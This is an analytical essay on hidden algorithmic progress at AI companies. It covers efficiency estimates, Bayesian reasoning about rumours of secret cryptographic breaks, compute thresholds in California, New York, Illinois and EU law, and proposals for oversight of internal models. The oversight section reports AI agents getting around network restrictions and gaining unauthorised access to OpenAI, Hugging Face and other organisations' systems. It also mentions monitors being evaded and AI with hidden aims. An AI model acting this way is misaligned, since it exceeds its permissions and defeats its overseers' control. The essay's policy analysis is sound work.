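Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that hidden differences between companies can distort estimates of the overall rate of progress. The regression understates progress if companies with better methods also use more data, because it attributes gains from the methods to the data. It overstates progress if better methods let companies use less data. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%. He compared the 2024 estimate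 with controlled experiments and made a first guess that it overstated the growth rate ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13%.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by studying families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe and differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. They subtracted that effect from the improvement in frontier models and attributed the rest, about sixfold a year, to methods. But the estimate was 4-fold using one Llama family, 5-fold using another and 20-fold using the newest, and the full range ran from 1 to 50.

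The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers reproduce a known capability with less compute. This should be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. For each capability level, the paper tracks the smallest amount of compute that had reached it. This amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, but the rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

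A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the high figure came from two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author replied with a rerun that excluded them, which gave an average of 44-fold and the same median. For the following year, the author forecast 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

A 2024 estimate implied that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain with known methods and could explain a factor of about 3,360, mostly by extrapolating from small experiments. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7.

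Secret methods may account for little of the missing factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens because the published figures for these were too uncertain. Together, the two omitted improvements could account for a factor of up to about five. The original figure of 22,000 could also be wrong.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Would it reveal a method that only one company uses? |
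|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | No, because it assumes all developers are equal |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Only as part of the general trend |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Rarely, because it omits closed models without good compute estimates |
| Gundlach and colleagues | No single rate | No, because it tests published methods |
| Mertens and colleagues | 7.5-fold over the whole period (shared progress only) | Yes, if the compute figures are right |

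All five estimates miss any method that a company has used only in unreleased models. People inside the companies know about such methods but have published little more than guesses. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the gain was about fourfold a year. His number would probably have been higher if Anthropic's private methods had been improving far faster than public ones, but this is weak evidence because the guess was rough and predates the models of 2026. Epoch AI's essay, whose author has worked on several of these estimates, puts the gain at about 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

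The disagreement affects practical questions, such as how soon a developer could train a dangerous model below a legal compute threshold. It also affects predictions of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or human researchers. Tadepalli (2026) modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the acceleration continued in 49% of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He calculated that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would.

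### The compute needed to find a new method

If only the largest companies could discover valuable methods, few rivals could rediscover them and secrets would last longer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed could do that many operations in under an hour and a half.

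A researcher limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the 36 methods. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some needed a lot of hardware for a short test. A university group or a small company could therefore have found many of the methods that leading developers use, and could find a new one and keep it secret.

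Among methods that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude many universities but not a well-funded start-up or a government.

Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers. His figures leave out failed attempts, most of the later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model, and everything that closed companies discovered and kept secret. Those companies may have methods that took far more computation to discover, and these would be the hardest for outsiders to rediscover.

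Large companies can also learn which ideas fail. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's essay. A company that has tested a hundred published ideas in large models knows which few are worth using, while rivals who have read the same papers have to repeat the failed tests at their own expense.

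## Forecasting when results may be hidden

Outsiders who don't know which methods a company has can't tell whether the event they are forecasting has already happened. They can still make reasonable forecasts if they specify exactly which event they are predicting and estimate how likely anyone would be to announce it.

### Three dates

A capability first exists on one date, insiders confirm it on a later one, and the public learns of it later still. According to OpenAI, its model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, a computer check confirmed the proof the next day, and the public heard on 26 October. The public has so far learned only part of the story about the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. AltcoinLog's *NSA post-quantum alert hits bitcoin, with no sign its keys are broken* (2026) points out that the agency did not name the affected systems or explain how the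 discoveries work.

Most forecasting questions are about when a result is announced, because nobody can settle a bet on an event that remains secret. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If a company finished such a system in March and announced it in November, the right answer would be November. A regulator who took that forecast as the date the system would exist would be eight months late.

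Some questions use an even later date. Manifold's *In what year will a quantum computer factor the RSA-2048 challenge number?* uses the year in which a peer-reviewed paper demonstrates it. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Google announced its elliptic-curve estimate on 31 March and that the reviewed version appeared on 21 August. A secret factorization by an intelligence agency would not affect the Manifold result, nor would one by an AI company using ordinary computers. Another Manifold question, *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?*, covers any kind of computer, but its title does not specify who has to know the factors.

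A prediction market can also fail to count a publicly known event because the event was never officially verified. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a 2006 market on whether North Korea would launch a test missile beyond its borders. It did, but the market paid nothing because the US Department of Defense never verified that the missile had left the country's airspace. The blogger would like to see a market on factoring the RSA challenge numbers by a given date. Anyone can check two factors by multiplying them, so this market would be easy to settle, but only if whoever had the factors revealed them.

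A forecast of the public date can be converted into a rough forecast of existence:

chance that it exists by a given year = chance that it is public by then / chance that an existing one would be public by then

Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that a company will have announced a certain system by 2030, and a 75% chance that it would have been announced by then if it existed. They should put the chance that the system exists by 2030 at 40%.

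### What silence is worth

The absence of news is evidence against a breakthrough only to the extent that somebody would have announced one. Bayes' rule shows how much to change one's mind. It uses odds, meaning the chance that a breakthrough exists divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it exists / chance of the evidence if it doesn't)

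If there is no breakthrough, silence is certain because there is nothing to announce. If there is one, the chance of silence is 1 − q, where q is the chance that somebody would have announced it by now. The likelihood ratio of silence for a breakthrough against no breakthrough is therefore 1 − q. In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that a breakthrough exists.

| Chance it would be public by now (q) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that it exists, after silence |
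|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18% |

A company that has built a much better product usually wants to sell it and is likely to announce it, so a year without an announcement is good evidence that no such product exists. A company that can break a cipher in daily use may tell a government and nobody else for months, so a year without news of a break is much weaker evidence that nobody can break the cipher.

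Some people went further and treated silence as evidence of a breakthrough. Analysts at the newsletter SemiAnalysis called cryptography "ominously absent" from OpenAI's recent mathematical results, according to bdnews24.com's *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. This argument works only if a company with nothing to hide would probably have published something on cryptography. If such a company had an even chance of publishing a minor result, and a company with a secret would publish nothing, the silence would double the odds of a secret. But OpenAI has reportedly told its researchers to avoid mathematics that might break encryption, which would leave the same gap even if it had no secret result.

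Franz Bruckhoff, the developer whose post helped spread the rumour about RSA, argued that a laboratory might delay announcing a break because of the consequences for national security, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*. He may be right, but this only reduces q, the probability that a break would be announced. Even if q were zero, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and silence would not change the odds of a break.

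### What a rumour is worth

A rumour is evidence too, and the same rule applies. If someone hears in late November 2026 that an AI company has broken RSA, the company may have a practical break of RSA, some other significant result about cryptography, or nothing. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Possibility | Chance before the rumour | Chance of such a rumour | Product | Chance after the rumour |
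|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical break of RSA | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Another significant result | 19% | 40% | 7.6% | 76% |
| Nothing | 80% | 2% | 1.6% | 16% |

The products add up to 10%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The rumour raises the probability that RSA has been broken eightfold, but only to 8%. It also makes it very likely that some real result exists, because people seldom start such a rumour about nothing, and a result on another subject can easily become a story about RSA as people repeat it.

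Scott Aaronson drew the same distinction on 25 November, when he wrote that several reliable sources had convinced him the laboratories held at least one major result, but that he was much less confident about what it was. Two days later he said he had specific information that a theoretical advance in code-breaking would soon appear and would not endanger systems in use, but only rumours of anything worse (Infobae, *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos*, 2026). According to Rzeczpospolita, he also told the Guardian that the result might prove something new about the security of encryption instead of breaking it. Anthropic's papers turned out to do some of each. Aaronson later compared his position to hearing meowing from a bag and being almost sure there was a cat inside, but being unable to confirm or dismiss reports of venomous snakes.

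The hardest figure to defend is the 2% chance that a rumour like this starts when there is nothing behind it. In November 2023 an anonymous post claimed that OpenAI had broken encryption and warned the NSA. MPost's *Alleged Q-Star Leak Triggers Buzz About AI Encryption Breakthrough at OpenAI* (2023) repeated the leaker's estimate that the leak was 70% likely to be genuine. No evidence of such a break has appeared since. If the 2% figure is raised to 10%, the chance that nothing exists rises from 16% to 49% in the example, and the chance of a practical break falls to 5%.

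The 2023 rumour had some basis, since OpenAI was working on the mathematical reasoning that seems to have led to o1. In September 2026, according to a post on Planet Musings, early rumours were that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes equations outright, when it had actually proved an important fact about their solutions. In both cases, people were right that the company had made progress but wrong about how much. But people are more likely to remember rumours that had some truth in them, so these cases probably make rumours look more reliable than they are.

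Once the real result comes out, it explains much of the rumour. By 1 December everyone knew that Anthropic had a lattice result. On the numbers above, such a result had a 40% chance of starting the RSA rumour by itself, so the rumour was only about twice as likely if a laboratory had also broken RSA. Forecasters should then have lowered the chance of a practical break from 8% to about 2%. The NSA's warning the next day was new evidence, so they needed to update the estimate again.

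A believable denial would have helped sooner. If companies denied 90% of false rumours and only 5% of true ones, a denial would have cut the estimated chance of a break from 8% to about 0.5%. Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken* reports that Ciaran Martin blamed governments as well as AI companies for the silence. However, silence from companies that rarely comment is weak evidence of a break. If they deny only a tenth of false rumours and no true ones, their silence raises the estimate from 8% to just under 9%.

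### Sources that repeat one another

Hearing a rumour from five people is much better evidence than hearing it from one if the five learned it separately. In the example, a second independent report with the same chances would raise the probability of a practical break to 17% and reduce the probability that there is nothing behind the rumour to below 1%. If the second person was only repeating the first, the probabilities should not change.

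Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency company Galaxy Digital, searched social media for the origin of the November rumours. CoinTurk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı* summarises his findings. In the earliest post, on 15 November, someone claimed that a laboratory had broken the elliptic-curve signatures that Bitcoin uses. Five days later a researcher wondered about an attack on Ring-LWE, a structured lattice problem. On 21 November somebody hinted at a fast factoring method, citing a friend's information from inside a laboratory, and on 24 November another user said they had heard of a proof that P equals NP. None of these people claimed to have seen a proof.

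By late November Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard about three separate breakthroughs, in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE. CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports this alongside Aaronson's statement. These may have been three results, or one result that people had described in three ways. The Ring-LWE version was close to what Anthropic published. But the first post came a day before Anthropic shared its results with outside cryptographers, so that briefing can't have been its source.

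Details also get lost faster than the general idea. Suppose each person who retells a story has an 80% chance of keeping the algorithm's name right and a 98% chance of keeping the fact that it concerns encryption. After four retellings, the name is still right 41% of the time and the subject 92%. According to ASCII.jp, Aaronson warned that the story might have changed in this way, and he could not trace who had told whom.

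Someone trying to judge a rumour should ask each source where they heard it. When Elon Musk repeated the rumour about RSA, he did not say who had told him or whether they had all read the same posts. His post showed only that he had heard the rumour, which was unsurprising by then.

### What prices reveal

Market prices might reflect hidden results, because people who know those results can make money by trading on them. *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely military events on the prediction market Polymarket win 52% of the time, and suggests that secret information may be leaking into the prices. If the bettors had paid prices that implied a 20% chance, for example, and those prices were accurate, they would have won about 20% of the bets. Skilled analysis of public information could explain part of the difference.

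Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should make prices more accurate. The blog Computational Complexity says this is true in the short run, but predicts that people will stop betting if they think insiders will take their money, leaving the market with less information.

In a prediction market on whether a company will announce a system by a deadline, an insider who knows that the company has the system but will keep it private until after the deadline has an incentive to bet against the announcement. That would make the market price a better forecast of the announcement but a worse guide to whether the system exists.

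News reports in November and December focused on the price of Bitcoin, which doesn't depend on RSA. AltcoinLog reports that on 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, Bitcoin was down 8.4% over 24 hours at about $54,680, after touching $50,855. If a break would wipe out 80% of Bitcoin's value, and fear of one caused the whole fall, traders had raised their estimate of the chance of a break by about 10 percentage points. But exchanges also closed about $1.56 billion of Bitcoin bets made with borrowed money, mostly bets on a rising price, and such forced sales push a price down further than the news alone would. Other cryptocurrencies fell too, and traders were worried about American interest rates. IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Falls Below $57,000* rightly cautions that the figures don't establish the cause.

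The first post Thorn found offered the elliptic-curve rumour as an explanation for falling cryptocurrency prices. Anyone who then took those prices as confirmation of the rumour was counting the same fact twice. In Blockworks' *Thursday links*, Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, describes a similar loop in an election for Virginia attorney general. Unverified claims about exit polls moved prediction markets, people posted the movement as breaking news, and the posts moved the markets again.

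### Mosca's inequality

Organisations that rely on encryption have to decide when to replace it, whatever they think of the rumours. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to new encryption, and z the years until somebody can break the old kind. The data are at risk if

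x + y > z

An organisation sends its last message under the old encryption in year y, and that message must stay secret until year x + y. An attacker can record the message and wait, so if the encryption is broken before then, the attacker can read it while it still needs to be secret. For digital signatures the condition is usually just y > z, because a signature needs to resist forgery only while people still rely on it.

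z should be the time until a break exists, even if the public hears about it years later. Suppose a company relies on RSA, needs five years of secrecy, and will take four years to migrate. Bettors on Manifold give a 32% chance of a published quantum break by the end of 2034 and 58% by the end of 2039, which implies that the chance reaches 50% in 2038, about 12 years from now. The company needs nine years, so measured against the date of a published break, its plan looks safe by three years.

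Now suppose somebody secretly finds a way to do the job with a twentieth of the hardware, the same reduction that Google announced for elliptic curves. If the largest quantum computers double in size every year, the reduction brings the break forward by

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 years

so z is really 7.7. The total of 9 now exceeds it, and everything the company sends in the last 1.3 years before it finishes migrating will become readable too soon. To be safe it would have to migrate in 2.7 years instead of four. If it learned of the method at once, it might manage this by spending more. If it learned a year later, it would have three years' work left and 1.7 years to do it in.

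Even without a hidden method, the plan is riskier than the comparison with 12 suggests. The company needs RSA to hold until the end of 2035, and the Manifold figures imply a roughly 37% chance that it won't. A careful company would set z below the midpoint, at a value that the true one is unlikely to fall below.

### How often progress jumps

The main argument against planning for hidden leaps is that leaps of any kind are rare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched nearly 40 technological trends for sudden jumps, measuring each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The group often chose trends because someone had suggested that they contained a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology generally. A forecaster who extended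 the existing trend would have done well most of the time.

One of the ten was the atomic bomb, which put explosive power per kilogram thousands of years ahead of its trend and which its builders had kept secret. Secrecy can even make steady progress look like a jump, because a group that improves a method gradually for six years and then publishes everything at once appears to have made six years of progress in a day.

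Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 are a useful test, because researchers have kept revising them. Gidney and Martin Ekerå gave the first figure below. Aaronson discusses the third in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, and Heffernan, who promotes his own company's post-quantum software, collects the others.

| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Reservation |
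|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | No such machine exists |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | No such machine exists |
| Early 2026 | 100,000 | No such machine exists |
| 22 October 2026 | 72,000 | A website post without a paper |
| 28 October 2026 | 22,593 | Assumes a type of qubit more reliable than any yet built |

From 2019 to 2025 the qubit requirement fell by a factor of about 1.65 a year, a trend that would bring it to roughly 485,000 by October 2026. The estimate of 72,000 is almost four years ahead of that trend and the estimate of 22,593 is about six years ahead, although part of the difference comes from more optimistic assumptions about hardware. AI Impacts set its threshold for a substantial jump at ten years, so neither would qualify. But either would use up the three-year margin in the example above, so a forecaster who correctly says that large jumps are rare can still give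 bad advice to an organisation with a small margin.

Recent surprises also weaken the case for relying on trends. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new attack on structured lattices both overturned assumptions that experts had relied on. According to Heffernan, Anthropic reported on 16 October that a model working for 53 hours had designed a circuit for elliptic-curve point addition with about a seventeenth of the gates of the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, concludes that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". If so, Bayesian estimates will often omit the possibility that matters.

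These surprises are a biased sample, since nobody reports that a cipher survived another month. The first two also gave attackers nothing they could use. Trends are most reliable for measures that combine many separate advances, such as an index of AI capabilities, because one discovery makes little difference to the total. But a single discovery can break a particular cipher, and a smooth trend in AI capabilities is poor evidence that nobody has made that discovery.

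## What law and oversight can see inside AI companies

Regulators need a definite event to bring a rule into effect. For most rules on advanced AI, that event is either training a model with more than a set amount of computation or releasing a model to other people. Officials can check both without understanding how the model works. But a company with a secret training method that needs less computation may never reach the threshold, and a company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't trigger rules that depend on release.

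### How a hidden method gets under a compute threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold in American law. New York and Illinois use the same number. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not account for the quality of the training method.

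Suppose a company finds a method that is 10 times as efficient and tells nobody. It trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, so that

effective compute = 10 × 10²⁵ = 10²⁶

The model is as capable as an ordinary one trained right at the threshold, but the company has used only a tenth of the operations that would bring it under the law. The company could keep increasing the operations it uses until its models matched ordinary ones trained with 10²⁷ operations, without breaking any rule or lying to anyone.

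Legislators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ as a precaution, but the law would then also cover every developer that uses ordinary methods at that scale to build much weaker models. Published progress also makes a threshold less effective over time, but officials can see that progress and adjust the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, which is one estimate among many, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years.

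A strong model can fall below the compute thresholds even without a secret method. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics, and DeepSeek built it from a model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European Union's.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered. This favours thresholds based on the number of computing operations, which outsiders can estimate from the hardware, over thresholds based on capability, which requires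 access to the model to measure.

Under the definitions, the heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with a brilliant method but no product would escape those duties even if it trained a model far above the threshold.

The other gap is distillation. New York's law, as first signed, also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has only the computing test. A company could therefore train a huge model, keep it private and sell a small one distilled from it. The company would not have to publish a risk report for either, because the small model is below the threshold and the huge one was never released.

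The largest companies are less able to avoid regulation. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and the leading companies have probably all done so. But most of a frontier developer's duties concern its frontier models, so even a large company could use a very efficient model below the threshold without reporting on it.

### What the rules require about internal models

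In early December 2026, the EU's and California's rules were in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's code. Most of Illinois' law was due to take effect the same day, but its requirements for a published safety framework and independent audits do not apply until 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

| | Who receives information about internal models | What the public gets | What a company may withhold |
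|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Summaries | Trade secrets, from the public |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Safety framework, and a report at each release | Trade secrets and security details, from published documents |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | Much as in California | Much as in California |
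| Illinois, SB 315 | The state's emergency agency, normally every three months, and an auditor | As in California, plus a redacted audit | The same, though the auditor sees everything relevant |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal entitlement | No legal limit |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, but only if it knows about them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release. The developer must also keep documentation covering its training methods and computation, and provide it to the AI Office on request. None of the three American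 state laws expressly entitles a regulator to a description of the training method.

The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only does research might qualify. Research and development before release is also largely outside the Act.

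Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code requires them to send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market, and the report must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office therefore learns how a company used a model internally, but perhaps only when the company is ready to sell it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this reporting to regulators with California's reports to the public.

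California requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. Before or when it releases a frontier model, the developer must also publish a report with basic facts and a summary of its risk assessments. It does not have to disclose in the report how it trained the model. Giving outside evaluators temporary access to a model does not count as a release.

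The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), which scored the August 2025 version, still lists "Internal use assessment publication" among its requirements. According to the California Legislature's analysis, later amendments made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be required to send the summaries.

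The definitions also limit what companies must report to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so a spy could copy a company's best model without triggering a report. Catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Using an AI-discovered attack on encryption to rob a bank does not clearly fit any of these, because a person, not the model, would commit the crime. California's law therefore probably did not require companies to report the encryption discoveries behind the NSA's warning.

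Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws follow one template. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and both require the regulator's agreement before a developer departs from the three-month schedule for internal summaries. New York's office may share those summaries with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing reports mentions incidents and whistleblowers but not the summaries. New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose who owns them.

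The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification, because the earlier laws rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

**The White House accord.** Six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that hid a model from its auditor would not break the law by violating it.

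### Power in the hands of a few people

Secret development could give a few people power that nobody else can check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Anybody who attempts this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle. If only a company's leaders or a few officials had access to such systems, they could use them to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else had comparable help.

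The argument depends on the systems being able to replace that many people, and on the group having a large enough lead. A six-month lead may not be enough by itself. But if the leading company's AI doubled the speed of its research while its rivals continued at the old pace, after a year it would have made two years of progress to their one, and its lead would have grown to 18 months. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but rivals use AI in their research too. If they sped up equally, the lead would not grow in this way.

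Publishing the methods would end the exclusive access, but it would also help careless developers, hostile governments and thieves. Davidson and his co-authors recommend narrower measures, such as giving several independent institutions access to powerful systems and disclosing what the systems can do. A company can do both without revealing how it trains its models.

Even limited disclosure could set off a race between AI companies. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that if a company revealed it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to move theirs too. They suggest giving such figures to regulators confidentially. That would protect against a race and still help officials notice a growing lead, but it would not reassure anyone who fears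 that the officials themselves might misuse the systems.

A secret project run jointly by a company and a federal agency could be largely invisible to the states. All three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### The loss of outside scrutiny

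Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the other main concern in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). If a company develops artificial general intelligence in secret, only a small group of its own staff can check its safety work for mistakes, and outside specialists who might have spotted an error never see the evidence. Those staff are in a hurry, work for people who want the project to succeed, and have probably already persuaded themselves that it is going well.

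Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the problem apparently helped Anthropic, a competitor, discover its own failures. After the disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

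Outsiders can also find weaknesses before they cause an incident. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers were presumably competent too, so an outside perspective may matter as much as skill.

The usual objection is that a company can't open itself to thousands of critics without informing rivals and thieves too. A full description of a monitoring system, for example, would help a hacker or a misbehaving model evade it. This is why Acharya and Delaney paired their call for oversight with one for better security. Kokotajlo's case mostly still holds, because critics can judge a company's evidence for safety without knowing how to reproduce the model. It is weaker when the training method is itself the source of the danger, because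 critics would then need to see what the company most wants to hide.

Charnock and colleagues note that a duty to disclose may also lead companies to examine their own practices less closely. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risks, so a developer that makes fewer or shallower assessments has less to report. The developer must still follow its published framework, which it writes itself.

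### What each remedy would reveal and leak

People who want more oversight have proposed several ways to get information out of companies without giving it to everyone.

| Remedy | Who would learn about internal work | Main risk of a leak | Would it reveal a hidden tenfold efficiency gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models | Regulators in detail, the public in summary | Research plans and weak points in safeguards | Only indirectly, through surprising capabilities |
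| Embedded evaluators | A few outsiders, continuously | An evaluator takes secrets to a rival | Probably, if they can see training records |
| Yearly audits | An auditor, then others after redaction | Small, because the company can restrict copying | Only if it affects compliance |
| Whistleblower protection | Government officials | Whatever the employee passes on | Only if the employee sees a danger or a violation |
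| Verified limits on research | Government or international inspectors | Code, plans and experimental records | Perhaps, but small experiments could escape |

### Reports on internal models

Charnock and colleagues found that neither California's law nor the EU's code specifies what a company should disclose about internal models. They drew up a list of questions in four categories: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has, and who is in charge. If a company will answer only a few, they would start with these:

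1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains its best models does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

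None of the questions covers the training method, so a rival could learn only a limited amount from a leaked report. The answer to the second question could still reveal the effects of a hidden method. An official who learned that a cheap internal model was far better than any public one would know that something had changed, even without knowing what. Such a report would therefore cover a powerful model that a company trained below the threshold, provided that the duty to report did not depend on the threshold.

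Outsiders would struggle to check the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a company that understated its best model's abilities could avoid attention from regulators and competitors for months. In California, it would risk a penalty of at most $1 million per violation if anyone found out.

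Apollo Research had already proposed broader measures in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It worried that AI systems with hidden aims could exploit their role in research, and that a company could automate its research and gain great power before anyone outside noticed. It wanted companies to give selected information to governments, set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, and create boards to oversee that use. Such boards would reveal very little confidential information, but outsiders would have to trust them.

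### Embedded evaluators and auditors

The independent assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September 2026 are supposed to have permanent, employee-like access. Evaluators who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions, compare a report with the underlying records and notice a project that nobody mentioned. They might also take secrets to a competitor, as both companies fear.

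Under a less intrusive arrangement, METR has already examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint assessment of their risks, according to Charnock and colleagues. One organisation could therefore compare four companies that hide their work from each other. But an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an unusually attractive target for thieves.

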